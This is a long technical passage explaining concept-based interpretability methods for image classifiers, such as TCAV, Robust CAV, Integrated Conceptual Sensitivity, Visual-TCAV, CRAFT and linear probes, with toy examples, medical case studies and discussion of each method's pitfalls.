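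At a middle layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" also received a high score for zebras. Kim and colleagues' significance test removed the dotted vectors at that layer, and "striped" was always the most important texture among the vectors that passed. The error was easy to spot because zebras are not dotted, but an equally wrong score would have looked like a finding if people had no firm expectation about the concept.

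The dumbbell result has better support. Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. Two years earlier, Google Research's *Inceptionism* had shown pictures generated from a network to reveal what it associated with dumbbells, and the dumbbells had a muscular arm attached. The post suggests that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without one. Two quite different techniques therefore found the same unexpected association. Neither gives a figure for how much the arms contribute, and the pictures of arms may have had other things in common, such as bare skin.

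Kim and colleagues also report that the concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", and that "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to race, which agrees with an earlier qualitative study of the same bias. A TCAV score is a good reason to investigate a suspected bias like this further. An auditor could, for instance, check whether the network recognises aprons less often when men wear them.

### Grading eye disease

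The medical test in the same paper concerns diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Doctors grade it from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) by looking for particular signs in a photograph of the back of the eye. Cleland (2023) sets out the criteria in *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*. An eye with mild disease (level 1) has only microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Haemorrhages put an eye at level 2 (moderate) or higher.

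For level 4, Kim and colleagues' scores were high for the signs doctors use and low for one with no bearing on the diagnosis. For level 1, microaneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did HMA (probably haemorrhages together with microaneurysms), a sign more typical of level 2. The network also often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor who advised Kim and colleagues said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight at level 1.

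The criteria describe how doctors should grade, not how the network does, so a result that departs from them is not an error of the method. The level 1 result is more interesting than the zebra result because of the pattern of mistakes, which came from the network's predictions and not from any concept vector. The pattern is consistent with the network handling this sign badly, but doesn't confirm it, because the network could confuse neighbouring grades for other reasons.

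Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, repeated the exercise with a different network, DenseNet-121. They used 45 images with each sign and 45 without it. They also balanced the other signs between the two sets, which is sensible because signs of the same disease tend to occur together. At level 1, microaneurysms ranked first, consistent with the criteria. At level 2, intraretinal microvascular abnormalities ranked first, although doctors associate them mainly with level 3. Storås and Sundgaard found that several level 2 images contained these abnormalities. The network had also graded several level 3 images as level 2.

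That inspection could have turned out differently, so it is evidence that the unexpected score reflected something in the data. But in both studies, hardly any result could have counted against TCAV, because a score that matched the medical criteria was treated as support for the method, and one that didn't was treated as a discovery about the network or its data. Testing the method itself requires a case with a known answer, such as Kim and colleagues' networks trained on captioned pictures.

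### From a positive derivative to a concept that matters

To get from "the derivative is positive for most zebras" to "stripes matter for the class zebra", one has to accept several premises:

1. The vector represents the concept and not something that accompanies it.
2. The response to a vanishingly small step indicates the response to a realistic change.
3. A higher logit for a class makes the network favour that class.
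4. The response to more of a concept reveals what the concept already present in the images contributes.
5. The share of positive signs measures how much the concept matters.

Kim and colleagues offer some direct evidence that their vectors represent the intended concepts. They sorted pictures by how closely the activations aligned with a CAV. The top three pictures of stripes for "CEO" were pinstripes, and the neckties closest to "model women" were all worn by women. The vectors had clearly picked up something relevant, but a "CEO" vector that retrieves suit fabric would presumably raise the score of any class in which suits matter, whether or not the network represents chief executives. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that a concept's score generally includes the contributions of correlated concepts. *Visual-TCAV* adds that a TCAV score does not show where in the pictures the concept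 is, which makes such a mix-up hard to notice.

*Concept activation vectors* (2025) warns that sensitivities and TCAV scores may also depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of comparison images, and considers an adversary who tries to push a class's score towards 0 or 1. Even with well-chosen images, the classifier's normal can be a poor estimate of the concept direction. In the earlier example with stripes and brightness, the logit's slope along the normal was negative even though stripes raised the logit, so the TCAV score would have been 0 instead of the 1 given by the true direction.

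If the tail is affine, its slope is the same everywhere, so the effect of a small step reliably predicts the effect of a larger one. For other tails, this prediction can fail, as it does for the grass below its threshold or when the output saturates. Schrouff and colleagues explain that a high derivative can accompany either a trivial increase in the prediction, say from 0.90 to 0.92, or a dramatic one, from 0.1 to 0.9. Achtibat and colleagues add that the gradients of very deep networks are noisy, which makes the sensitivities of single images unstable. For reasons like these, *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (2024) replaces the plain gradient in TCAV with one accumulated along a path from a baseline image.

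### Why a higher logit may not favour the class

The premise about logits sounds harmless, but it can fail completely. A classifier usually turns its logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating along $v$ gives

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial v} = p_k \left( \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial v} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial v} \right).$$

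The probability of a class therefore rises only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average of all the logits. Suppose the toy network has a second class, "tiger", with the logit $3a_1 - 4$. For $x_1$, the zebra logit is 2 and the tiger logit is −1, so the probability of "zebra" is 95%. One more unit of stripes raises the logits to 4 and 2, which lowers the probability to 88%, even though stripes still have a TCAV score of 1 for zebras.

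In the retinopathy result, the high score for HMA at level 1 means that HMA raised the level 1 logit. By itself, that would make the network more likely to grade a level 1 eye correctly. HMA can explain why the network chose level 2 instead only if it raises the level 2 logit even faster, which the level 1 score does not measure.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function to every logit can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily. The probabilities stay the same because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In the toy network, adding $-3a_1$ to both logits changes the zebra logit's sensitivity to stripes from 2 to −1. This lowers the TCAV score from 1 to 0 without changing the prediction on any image.

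*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) alters VGG19, a standard network, in this way. The change badly distorted the heatmaps based on logits but left those based on probabilities unchanged. A network that has not been deliberately altered could still have the same problem to some degree, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities and so does not determine any amount added equally to all the logits. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could produce networks with identical outputs but very different logit gradients.

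How often this happens by accident is unclear. Srinivas and Fleuret observe that the logit gradients of ordinary networks tend to highlight sensible parts of the picture rather than arbitrary ones. They hypothesize that a class's logit partly reflects how typical an image is of that class, and in their experiments, training a network to strengthen this link made its gradients more informative. If they are right, a positive sensitivity to stripes may partly mean that stripes make an image more typical of zebras, which does not imply that the network uses stripes to tell zebras from horses.

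A simple precaution is to differentiate the gap between two logits, such as zebra minus horse, so that anything common to both cancels. Differentiating the probability also works. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a corresponding result for one type of heatmap, where switching from logits to probabilities amounts to subtracting the maps of the other classes. In its example, the logit-based heatmap for a cat also highlighted a dog in the same picture.

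### Sensitive to a concept, or dependent on it

A network can be sensitive to a concept that is missing from the image. A toy image with no stripes and 2 units of grass has a logit of 1, all from the grass, yet its sensitivity to stripes is 2, the same as for the striped images. The derivative measures how the logit would change if stripes were added. Achtibat and colleagues draw the same distinction between a change in the output and a contribution to it. Yeh and colleagues add that a high TCAV score shows only that a concept is related to the prediction. Several tested concepts may be mildly related to a class while the decisive one goes untested because nobody thought to collect images of it.

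Schrouff and colleagues tested the score on a concept that was irrelevant to a network's task. They trained a small network to classify bars in noisy pictures as horizontal or vertical. The bars were red or green, and their colour was independent of their orientation. The network classified every test picture correctly. Its layers still encoded colour, and at two of the three layers the TCAV scores for colour passed the significance test, as if colour influenced the answer.

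The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, so counting signs probably explains part of the result. Perfect accuracy shows that colour never decided an answer, but the logit may still have depended on it slightly, and even a slight slope produces an extreme score if it has the same sign on most images. A slight but real influence can't explain the whole result, though, because moving from red to green appeared to raise the logit at the first two layers and lower it at the third. Repainting a bar in a given picture can't do both, since its effect on the logit doesn't depend on which layer is measured.

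## Size of effect: finite steps and contributions to the output

Suppose an auditor finds that a skin classifier's melanoma logit has a positive derivative along the direction for surgical ink. The derivative is only the rate of change at the image's current activation. The auditor can't tell from it how far the logit would rise if ink appeared on a clean photograph, or how much of an inked photograph's logit comes from the ink.

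These quantities differ even in the toy network, where the zebra logit is $2a_1 + \max(0, a_2 - 1)$. The images $x_1$ and $x_2$ both have 1 unit of stripes, but $x_1$ has 0.5 units of grass and $x_2$ has 2. The last column of the table shows how far the logit falls when the amount of the concept drops to zero.

| Concept and image | Derivative | Change after one more unit | Logit owed to the concept |
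|---|---|---|---|
| Grass in $x_1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Grass in $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stripes in $x_1$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Stripes in an image that has none | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Watermark in $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As before, the derivative doesn't capture the 0.5 that one more unit of grass would add to the logit of $x_1$, and it is 2 for stripes even in an image without stripes. Multiplying the derivative by the amount of the concept doesn't give the contribution either. For the grass in $x_2$, the product is 1 × 2 = 2, twice the actual contribution, because the first unit of grass only brings the activation up to the threshold and adds nothing to the logit.

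### Taking a finite step

Robust CAV, the method of Pfau and colleagues, moves the activation a set distance along the CAV and runs the tail again. Let $p_{l,k}(a)$ be the probability that the network gives class $k$ when layer $l$ has the activation $a$, and let $v$ have length 1. The score for one image is

$$s_{C,k}(x) = p_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \alpha v\big) - p_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the length of the step. Because the score compares probabilities, it also registers what the step does to the other classes. In the toy network with "tiger" as a second class, a step of 1 along grass gives $x_1$ a zebra score of 0.018. A step of 1 along stripes gives −0.072, because stripes raise the tiger logit faster than the zebra logit.

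For a whole class, Pfau and colleagues count the images whose score is not negative and subtract a half:

$$S_{C,k} = -0.5 + \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbb{1}\big[s_{C,k}(x) \ge 0\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the class score runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Pfau and colleagues interpret 0 as irrelevance, but the formula doesn't give 0 to a concept the network ignores. A step along the watermark changes neither logit, so $s = 0$ for both images. The condition $s \ge 0$ counts both as positive, so the watermark gets the top score of +0.5, the same as grass. Stripes get −0.5. The TCAV score errs in the opposite direction, giving an unused concept the lowest score. Counting each zero as half a positive would correct the watermark's score to 0. Exact zeros are rare with fitted vectors, though they can also occur when a computer rounds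 two probabilities very close to 1 to the same number.

The class score also discards the size of the effect, and measuring that size was a main reason for taking a finite step. A plain average of $s$ over the images would keep it. With an affine tail and only two classes, a given step moves every image's probability in the same direction, so the class score is always −0.5 or +0.5, however weak the concept. Pfau and colleagues use the class score mainly to check whether a network relies on a concept systematically, and they use a permutation test to compare it with scores from shuffled concept labels.

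Pfau and colleagues use a step length of $\alpha = 10$ throughout. They advise choosing a length that gives image scores between 0.001 and 0.1, the range they saw in their own benchmarks, because users rarely know the true effect. They also tried four lengths at an early layer of the tissue classifier, with contrast as the concept.

| Step length | Average image score | Pairs of images in the right order |
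|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 91% |

The last column compares the scores with the effect of actually changing the contrast. The ordering remained largely consistent over a thousandfold range of step lengths. The average score grew in proportion to step length up to 10, much as a derivative would predict, but not at 100.

The advice sets the step length by the size of the effect that the step is supposed to measure. A concept with almost no influence would need a very long step to reach 0.001, and its score would then look like that of an influential concept. The sizes of scores from different step lengths are therefore not comparable. Even a fixed length of 10 is hard to interpret without knowing how large the layer's activations are.

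### Dividing up the present output

Measuring how much a concept contributes to an output requires another output to compare it with. Integrated gradients, an older method for pixel heatmaps, makes this comparison explicit by using a baseline image, such as a black one. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image and credits each pixel with its change in value times the average derivative of the output with respect to that pixel along the way. The credits add up exactly to the difference between the outputs for the two images, a property called completeness.

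Schrouff and colleagues adapt this to concepts under the name Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS). The calculation has four steps.

1. Choose a baseline activation $a'$, for instance the activation of a black image.
2. Draw a straight line from $a'$ to the image's own activation $a$.
3. Average the derivative of the output along $v$ over all the points on this line.
4. Multiply the average by the distance between $a'$ and $a$ as measured along $v$.

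Together they give

$$\text{ICS}_{C,k}(x) = \big((a - a') \cdot v\big) \int_0^1 \nabla h_{l,k}\big(a' + t(a - a')\big) \cdot v \; dt.$$

Schrouff and colleagues apply the formula to class probabilities, but it also works for logits. In the toy network, take $x_2$ and a baseline of zeros. The amount of grass rises from 0 to 2 along the line, and the slope is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, an average of 0.5. Grass therefore contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 and stripes contribute 1 × 2 = 2, which add up to the logit of 3. For the image without stripes, the distance along the stripe vector is 0, so the contribution is 0 whatever the derivative is.

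The sum is correct here because the toy concepts lie along separate axes and together cover everything the tail uses. User-defined concepts rarely meet these conditions, so ICS lacks the completeness of integrated gradients. Reversing $v$ also changes the sign of both factors and leaves their product unchanged, so "striped" and "not striped" get the same ICS. A positive value means that the image's position on the concept's axis raised the output compared with the baseline, which can happen because the image lacks something that would have lowered the output.

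The baseline can be far from neutral. Schrouff and colleagues tested several baselines on the network that classifies bars as vertical or horizontal. The network gave a black image a 62% probability of showing a vertical bar, and a white image 100%. Random noise images averaged 60%, but the network confidently classified most individual ones as either vertical or horizontal.

They therefore also tried baselines made by subtracting the concept from the image's own activation, $a' = a - \lambda v$. The whole line then runs along $v$, and for a unit vector the integral collapses to

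$$\text{ICS}_{C,k}(x) = h_{l,k}(a) - h_{l,k}(a - \lambda v).$$

This is a finite step taken backwards, and choosing $\lambda$ raises the same problem as choosing Robust CAV's step length. Schrouff and colleagues note that a small $\lambda$ makes every score small, while a large one can make every direction look relevant. They leave the choice to future work.

### How ICS performed

In the network that classifies bars by orientation, colour had been significant under TCAV, but its ICS was close to zero. ICS for orientation was about +50 percentage points on vertical bars and −50 on horizontal ones. These figures match the network's behaviour, since recolouring a bar changed the predicted probability by only about 0.001 on average.

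Schrouff and colleagues took two networks, one trained to recognise a concept and one for which it was irrelevant, and subtracted the concept's highest score in the second from its score in the first. The ideal gap for the TCAV score is 0.5, because the concept should score 1 in the first network and 0.5 in the second. For ICS, any clearly positive gap is good. With a black baseline, the median ICS gaps for bars ranged from 0.33 to 0.56 over two concepts and three layers, with fairly narrow intervals. The TCAV gaps had medians of 0, 0.93 or 1, and their 95% intervals ran from 0 to 1 for five of the six concept-layer combinations, because the score for an irrelevant concept kept flipping between extremes.

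A second test used objects pasted onto photographs of scenes, and its results depended heavily on the baseline. The table shows the median gaps at the last layer of ResNet-50 for two of the concepts.

| Baseline | Bamboo forest | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Concept subtracted, $\lambda = 100$ | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Black image | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Nearest activation with an undecided output | 0.03 | 0.05 |

All of these are positive, so ICS distinguishes relevant concepts from irrelevant ones with each baseline. But "bamboo forest" scores thirty times as high with one baseline as with another, so it is hard to interpret any of the scores as the concept's share of the output. Two layer blocks earlier, the gaps with a black image were almost zero. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that the CAVs are the cause, because a vector fitted to few images in a large space is inaccurate, which shrinks the projection.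 In the bars network, cutting the number of images per dimension from 30 to 0.1 reduced the gap from about 45% to 15%.

ICS can separate concepts with similar TCAV scores. For the class "basketball", the ball, jersey, floor and hoop all had a TCAV score of 1, while perceived gender and race scored 0.85 and 0.91. The ball ranked first by ICS, followed by the hoop, then the floor and jersey. The ICS scores for gender and race were indistinguishable from those of vectors fitted to shuffled labels, though this does not prove the network unbiased, as Schrouff and colleagues note.

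They also asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would call each of 40 pictures a zebra. Participants without explanations were right 69% of the time, and those with class-level scores 65%. A third group, who also saw the ICS of each picture, reached 82%. Most of the gain came from pictures that the network classified correctly. On the 11 it got wrong, which an auditor most needs to understand, accuracy rose only from 68% to 74%, too little to be significant with so few pictures.

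### Contributions with a place in the picture

*Visual-TCAV* combines a concept's contribution to the output with a map of where the concept is. It starts from a difference-of-means CAV, averaged over positions so that each channel $i$ has one weight $p_i$. At each position of the grid, it multiplies every channel by its weight and adds the results. It then sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest, so that 0 corresponds to a typical random image and 1 to a typical concept image. This produces the concept map $\hat M$, which does not depend on any class.

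The contribution comes from integrated gradients on the layer's activations. The baseline is a block of zeros, and the output is the logit of class $k$. This gives each channel a credit at each position. The method discards negative credits, then rescales the others so that their sum equals the rise in the class's logit above the baseline, divided by the largest such rise for any class. Finally, it combines the rescaled credits $\hat G_i$ with the map:

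$$\text{attribution} = \sum_{\text{positions}} \hat M \cdot \sum_i \hat p_i\, \hat G_i.$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the channel weight with negative values set to zero and the largest set to 1. In the toy network with $x_2$, the credits are 2 for stripes and 1 for grass. If the concept map is 1 and zebra has the largest rise, the credits become two thirds and one third, and stripes get an attribution of 0.67.

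The figure of more than half for "spotted", in the example of the ox mistaken for a dalmatian, comes from this method and is a share of the positive evidence only. Because the method drops negative credits, it can't show that spots also counted against "ox", and a class with strong evidence both for and against it appears to have only evidence for it.

One test of the attributions used five networks trained on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras. A letter in a coloured square was stamped on 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training pictures, with a different letter for each class. Each network then classified 200 pictures per class with the wrong letter, so its accuracy would collapse if it relied on the letter rather than the object. As the share of stamped pictures grew, the attribution of "zebra" fell along with accuracy, and that of the cucumber's letter C rose. The network trained entirely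 on stamped pictures ignored the zebra's letter and classified anything without a C or a T as a zebra. The method reflected this unexpected strategy by giving the letter Z an attribution near zero. TCAV scores were high for both objects and letters in every network trained with stamped pictures, so they could not show which mattered more.

The choice of baseline made much less difference than it did for ICS. Replacing the zeros with the average activation of random images, or with noise, changed the attributions by 0.009 to 0.027 on average in three networks, and the rank correlation between images stayed at about 0.97 or higher. One likely reason is the rescaling, which ties the sum of the credits to the class's standing relative to other classes. The test also used concepts with an obvious link to their class, such as stripes for zebras, so attributions could be less stable for concepts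 with a weaker link.

A further experiment gradually subtracted the component along the CAV from the last layer's activations and averaged the class logit over the process. The more a concept matters, the lower this average should be. In ResNet50V2, it was 14.2 for the concepts with the highest attribution in their class, 18.4 for the second-highest and 18.9 for the third-highest. VGG16 and InceptionV3 gave the same order with smaller gaps. This supports the ranking of the vectors, but it cannot show that a vector represents its concept, because the subtraction uses the same vector as the attribution.

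### Variance, relevance and blanked regions

Other methods report quantities that look like contributions but have different units. CRAFT, the method of Fel and colleagues, splits the activations of a class's images into a small set of recurring components and treats these as the concepts. It then multiplies the amount of each concept by an independent random number between 0 and 1, many times over, and records the output $Y$. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is

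$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \text{all multipliers except } M_i)\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

The numerator is the average variance that remains when only concept $i$ varies. For $x_2$ in the toy network, stripes get 0.76 and grass 0.24, even though their contributions to the logit are 2 and 1. The index measures a share of variance and has no sign, so a concept that lowered the logit by 2 would also score 0.76 here. The index ranks concepts well. On more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol index lowered the logit faster than removing them in order of their TCAV score.

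Concept relevance propagation, from Achtibat and colleagues, changes no activations. It starts with the output of a class and passes it backwards through the network as "relevance". A unit $j$ with relevance $R_j$ divides it among its inputs in proportion to what each added to its sum:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}.$$

Each layer therefore passes on as much relevance as it receives. To isolate a concept, the method blocks all relevance at a chosen layer except what flows through that concept's channels. The relevance that reaches the pixels forms a heatmap for the concept alone, and the sum of the heatmap is the concept's signed contribution. The concepts are channels that a person names after looking at example images, so a user who starts with a set of concepts must first find the matching channels.

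In a user study, people judged from such explanations whether a black border had influenced a prediction. They recognised an influence in 89% of cases where there was one, and correctly ruled it out in 73% of the others. With the best of four ordinary heatmaps, the figures were 75% and 53%.

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, go back to the picture for part of the answer. Their system asks a language model for typical attributes of a class, such as "yellow beak", and uses a segmentation model to find them in photographs. It builds difference-of-means CAVs from the segments and multiplies a concept map much like Visual-TCAV's by relevance scores for the class. The sum over the map, averaged over a class's images, is the concept's importance for the class. For a single image, the system also zeroes the regions where the map is above its mean and records the relative drop in probability,

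$$w = \frac{p_k(x) - p_k(x \text{ without the region})}{p_k(x) + \epsilon},$$

where the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A fall from 0.9 to 0.45 gives a $w$ of 0.5. These drops serve as weights for adding the concepts' maps into one heatmap.

Elisha and colleagues tested this heatmap by revealing or deleting pixels in order of importance. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it scored 59.1 for revealing (higher is better) and 8.5 for deleting (lower is better), compared with 58.0 and 9.5 for the best of eight heatmap methods. When they built the CAVs from whole images, as Visual-TCAV does, the scores worsened to 57.0 and 10.6. Because they tested the combined heatmap, these results only indirectly support the figure for any one concept.

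### Steps that no image can reproduce

A step along a CAV can produce negative activations, even in a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, subtracting 2 units of stripes from $x_1$, which has only 1, leaves −1, and the toy tail's logit falls by 4. Half of that fall comes from going below zero, to an amount of stripes that no picture can have. In a real network, the tail's response to such values is an accident of training, since no training image produces them.

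Robust CAV has no safeguard against this apart from its advice on step length, and ICS with a subtracted concept has the same weakness. Schrouff and colleagues reflected activations across the boundary of the concept classifier, which reversed its output. They could then find images with the reflected activations that looked identical to the originals, and the network's prediction for them did not change. So even when an image exists for the new activation, the concept may not have visibly changed in it.

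With a black image as the baseline, both ends of the path belong to real inputs, but the points in between are mixtures that may not belong to any. Visual-TCAV's block of zeros may also be an activation that no image produces. Its removal experiment is more careful, subtracting only the part of the concept that exceeds the average in random images and resetting any negative activations to zero. CRAFT scales its components down, but never below zero. Because its random multipliers are independent, however, it can combine amounts that never occur together. ConEx zeroes regions of a photograph, so the input is still a picture, but the network may respond to the hole, a problem with altering pixels that Elisha and colleagues acknowledge.

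Concept relevance propagation avoids this difficulty by using the image's own activations. But its scores depend on a rule for dividing relevance, and it does not confirm them directly by measuring a change in the output.

A partial check on a finite step takes little computation. The products $a \cdot v$ for real concept images show how far activations normally extend along the vector, and a step should keep $a \cdot v$ within that range. This check catches the worst cases, but it doesn't guarantee that the other numbers in the activation still fit.

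### Two concepts with one effect

Suppose a tail computes the dalmatian logit as $\min(1, s + b)$, where $s$ is the amount of spots and $b$ the amount of black-and-white coat. In a typical photograph of a dalmatian, $s$ and $b are both 1, so the logit is 1, and either concept alone would give the same logit. How much of the logit should we attribute to each concept?

The size of the effect depends on the method and on the vectors. The two CAVs can point along separate axes if the concept sets include spotted shirts and black-and-white cows, but both become (0.71, 0.71) if every example shows both features. The table gives each concept's score, which is the same for both. The Visual-TCAV scores assume that the concept fills the picture and that "dalmatian" has the largest rise in logit.

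| Method | Separate vectors | One shared vector |
|---|---|---|
| One unit more of the concept | 0 | 0 |
| ICS, concept fully subtracted | 0 | 1 |
| ICS, baseline of zeros | 0.5 | 1 |
| Visual-TCAV | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.6 | – |
| Concept relevance propagation | 0.5 | – |

With separate vectors, a step along either one doesn't change the logit, because the other concept keeps it at its ceiling. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the network ignores both concepts. Methods that start from zero split the credit evenly between them. This is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the network determines which half of the logit belongs to the spots. The Sobol indices add up to 1.2 because each includes the interaction between the two concepts.

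When two concepts share a vector, each is credited with the whole logit, so together they seem to explain twice the output. For this reason, *Visual-TCAV* warns against adding up attributions, using "car" and "wheel" as its example. The last two methods have no entry because they don't fit a vector to each concept set. CRAFT would probably find a single component for features that always appear together. ConEx has a similar problem in the image, because the spots and the coat cover the same pixels and blanking out one removes the other.

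Removing the two concepts separately and then together shows that they are interchangeable here, which a single score per concept cannot convey. Removing either one alone does not lower the output, but removing both lowers it by 1.

However, concepts that occur together can affect the output differently. Achtibat and colleagues examined a group of channels that all responded to buttons, whether on laptops or remote controls. The channels had partly similar activations but were not redundant, because the network used the differences between them to tell the two devices apart. For the class "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed.

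## Encoded in a layer or used by the output

Derivatives, finite steps and contributions describe how the later layers respond when activations move along a vector. They don't establish that the concept can be decoded from the layer. Probes measure whether it can, but people often take a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network relies on the concept.

For a concept that is either present or absent, the usual measure of encoding is the accuracy of a linear probe on held-out images. For a measured concept such as the area of cell nuclei, it is the $R^2$ of a linear regression on held-out images,

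$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j (c_j - \hat c_j)^2}{\sum_j (c_j - \bar c)^2},$$

where $c_j$ is the measurement for image $j$, $\hat c_j$ the prediction and $\bar c$ the average measurement. Perfect predictions give 1. Predicting the average for every image gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative number.

A linear probe can decode the toy watermark perfectly, but the watermark has no effect on the output. In other cases, the output depends on a concept that a linear probe can't decode.

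| | The concept changes the output | The concept doesn't change the output |
|---|---|---|
| **A linear probe can read it** | Stripes in the toy network | The watermark in the toy network |
| **A linear probe can't read it** | Whether two marks differ in colour | The brand of the camera, if it leaves no trace in the layer |

The example with two marks needs a different network. Suppose each picture contains a left and a right mark, each red or green at random. The layer has two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, which are 1 if the left and right marks, respectively, are red and 0 if they are green. The tail computes the logit $|a_1 - a_2|$, which is 1 if the colours differ and 0 if they match. The pictures with different colours lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the others at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no straight line separates the two groups, as with the tigers and zebras. The difference of means is zero,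 so it gives no direction along which to measure an effect. A probe can therefore have low accuracy for a concept even when the output depends entirely on it.

### A sum that the network stores but doesn't use

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give an example of perfect encoding without use. Their small network receives three whole numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and returns their sum. In between, it has a layer of three units with the values

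$$(i + j,\;\; i + j + k,\;\; k).$$

The output equals the second unit. A probe on the first unit recovers $i + j$ without error, but changing that unit does not affect the output.

This case is subtler than the watermark because the output does depend on $i + j$, but only through the second unit. The first unit equals $i + j$, and so does the second unit minus the third. Several concept vectors fitted to the whole layer therefore predict the sum perfectly but imply different effects on the output.

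| Vector that predicts $i + j$ | $R^2$ | Sensitivity of the output (vector scaled to length 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1, −1) | 1 | 0.71 |
| (2/3, 1/3, −1/3) | 1 | 0.41 |

The last of these is the shortest vector that fits, and many regression programs would return it. None of these vectors shows how the layer changes when the sum rises. If $k$ is unrelated to $i + j$, raising the sum by 1 moves the activations by (1, 1, 0), and the covariance formula gives the same vector. The output then rises by 1, as it should. So even a perfect $R^2$ doesn't determine whether the sensitivity is zero.

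Geiger and colleagues test whether the output uses an encoded concept by swapping activations between inputs. For example, run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the first unit's value with its value for (4, 5, 6). If the output took $i + j$ from that unit, it would change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In this network it stays at 6. The swap needs no concept vector, but it requires a guess about where the network encodes the concept.

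### Detecting a concept that isn't there

A probe can also score well when the layer has no separate trace of the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed this with networks that classify text. They trained one network to decide whether a sentence contradicts another. The concept was the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never", which are common in contradictions. The training examples contained no negation words, so the network could not learn to use them.

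They then trained probes to detect negation from the network's activations, and varied how often the labels "negation" and "contradiction" agreed in the probe's data. When the labels agreed half the time, and so were unrelated, the probe was right about 50% of the time. Its accuracy rose as the labels agreed more often, although the network was the same. The same pattern appeared for sentence length in a second network, which detected number words in artificial sentences.

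If a layer encodes only contradiction, and the negation and contradiction labels match in 80% of examples, a probe that reports "negation" for every contradiction is right 80% of the time. That figure correctly measures how well negation can be predicted from the layer in those data, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the layer represents negation itself. Held-out examples don't expose this mistake if they contain the same correlation.

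A better test uses only examples where the two labels disagree, such as contradictions without negation words. The probe in the 80% example would get all of these wrong. Kumar and colleagues base a "spuriousness score" on this idea. It compares a probe's accuracy on such examples with the accuracy of a probe trained on data without the correlation.

They also prove that a probe may use other features even when doing so doesn't improve its accuracy. The proof covers probes that, like an SVM, place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Suppose a layer has one number for stripes and one for grass, both centred on zero, and the probe is trained on four images.

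| Image | Stripes | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Faint stripes, with grass | 1 | 1 |
| Bold stripes, without grass | 3 | −1 |
| Nearly plain, without grass | −1 | −1 |
| Completely plain, with grass | −3 | 1 |

Stripes alone separate the first two images from the others, and grass is equally common in both groups. But a boundary that uses only stripes is 1 unit from the nearest images. Giving grass the same weight as stripes increases this distance to 1.41, so the probe's vector is (0.71, 0.71). The probe is 100% accurate with or without grass, so its accuracy can't show that the vector mixes the two. A logit that responds only to grass would appear sensitive to "stripes".

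Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed the same problem in photographs with their probes for absent concepts. High accuracy is therefore only a minimum requirement for a concept vector.

### How readability changes with depth

Kim and colleagues measured the accuracy of their concept classifiers at each layer, using a held-out set a third as large as the training set. Colours were easy to detect throughout the network. Accuracy for more complex concepts, such as objects and people, rose with depth. They treat these accuracies as a lower bound on where the network learns a concept, because a linear classifier can miss a concept that the layer encodes in another form.

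Later layers can make a concept easier to read by rearranging information about the picture. They add none, because each layer receives this information only from the layer before it. In the example with two marks, a linear probe can't detect from $a_1$ and $a_2$ whether the colours differ. If the next layer computes $|a_1 - a_2|$, a linear probe on that layer can detect the difference from that number alone.

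The pattern depends on the concept and on how the researcher prepares the activations. For the breast tissue classifier, *Concept attribution* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2020) reports the following $R^2$ for the area of cell nuclei.

| Preparation of the activations | First layer | Early block (res2a) | Last block (res5a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Maximum of each channel | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
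| Average of each channel | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

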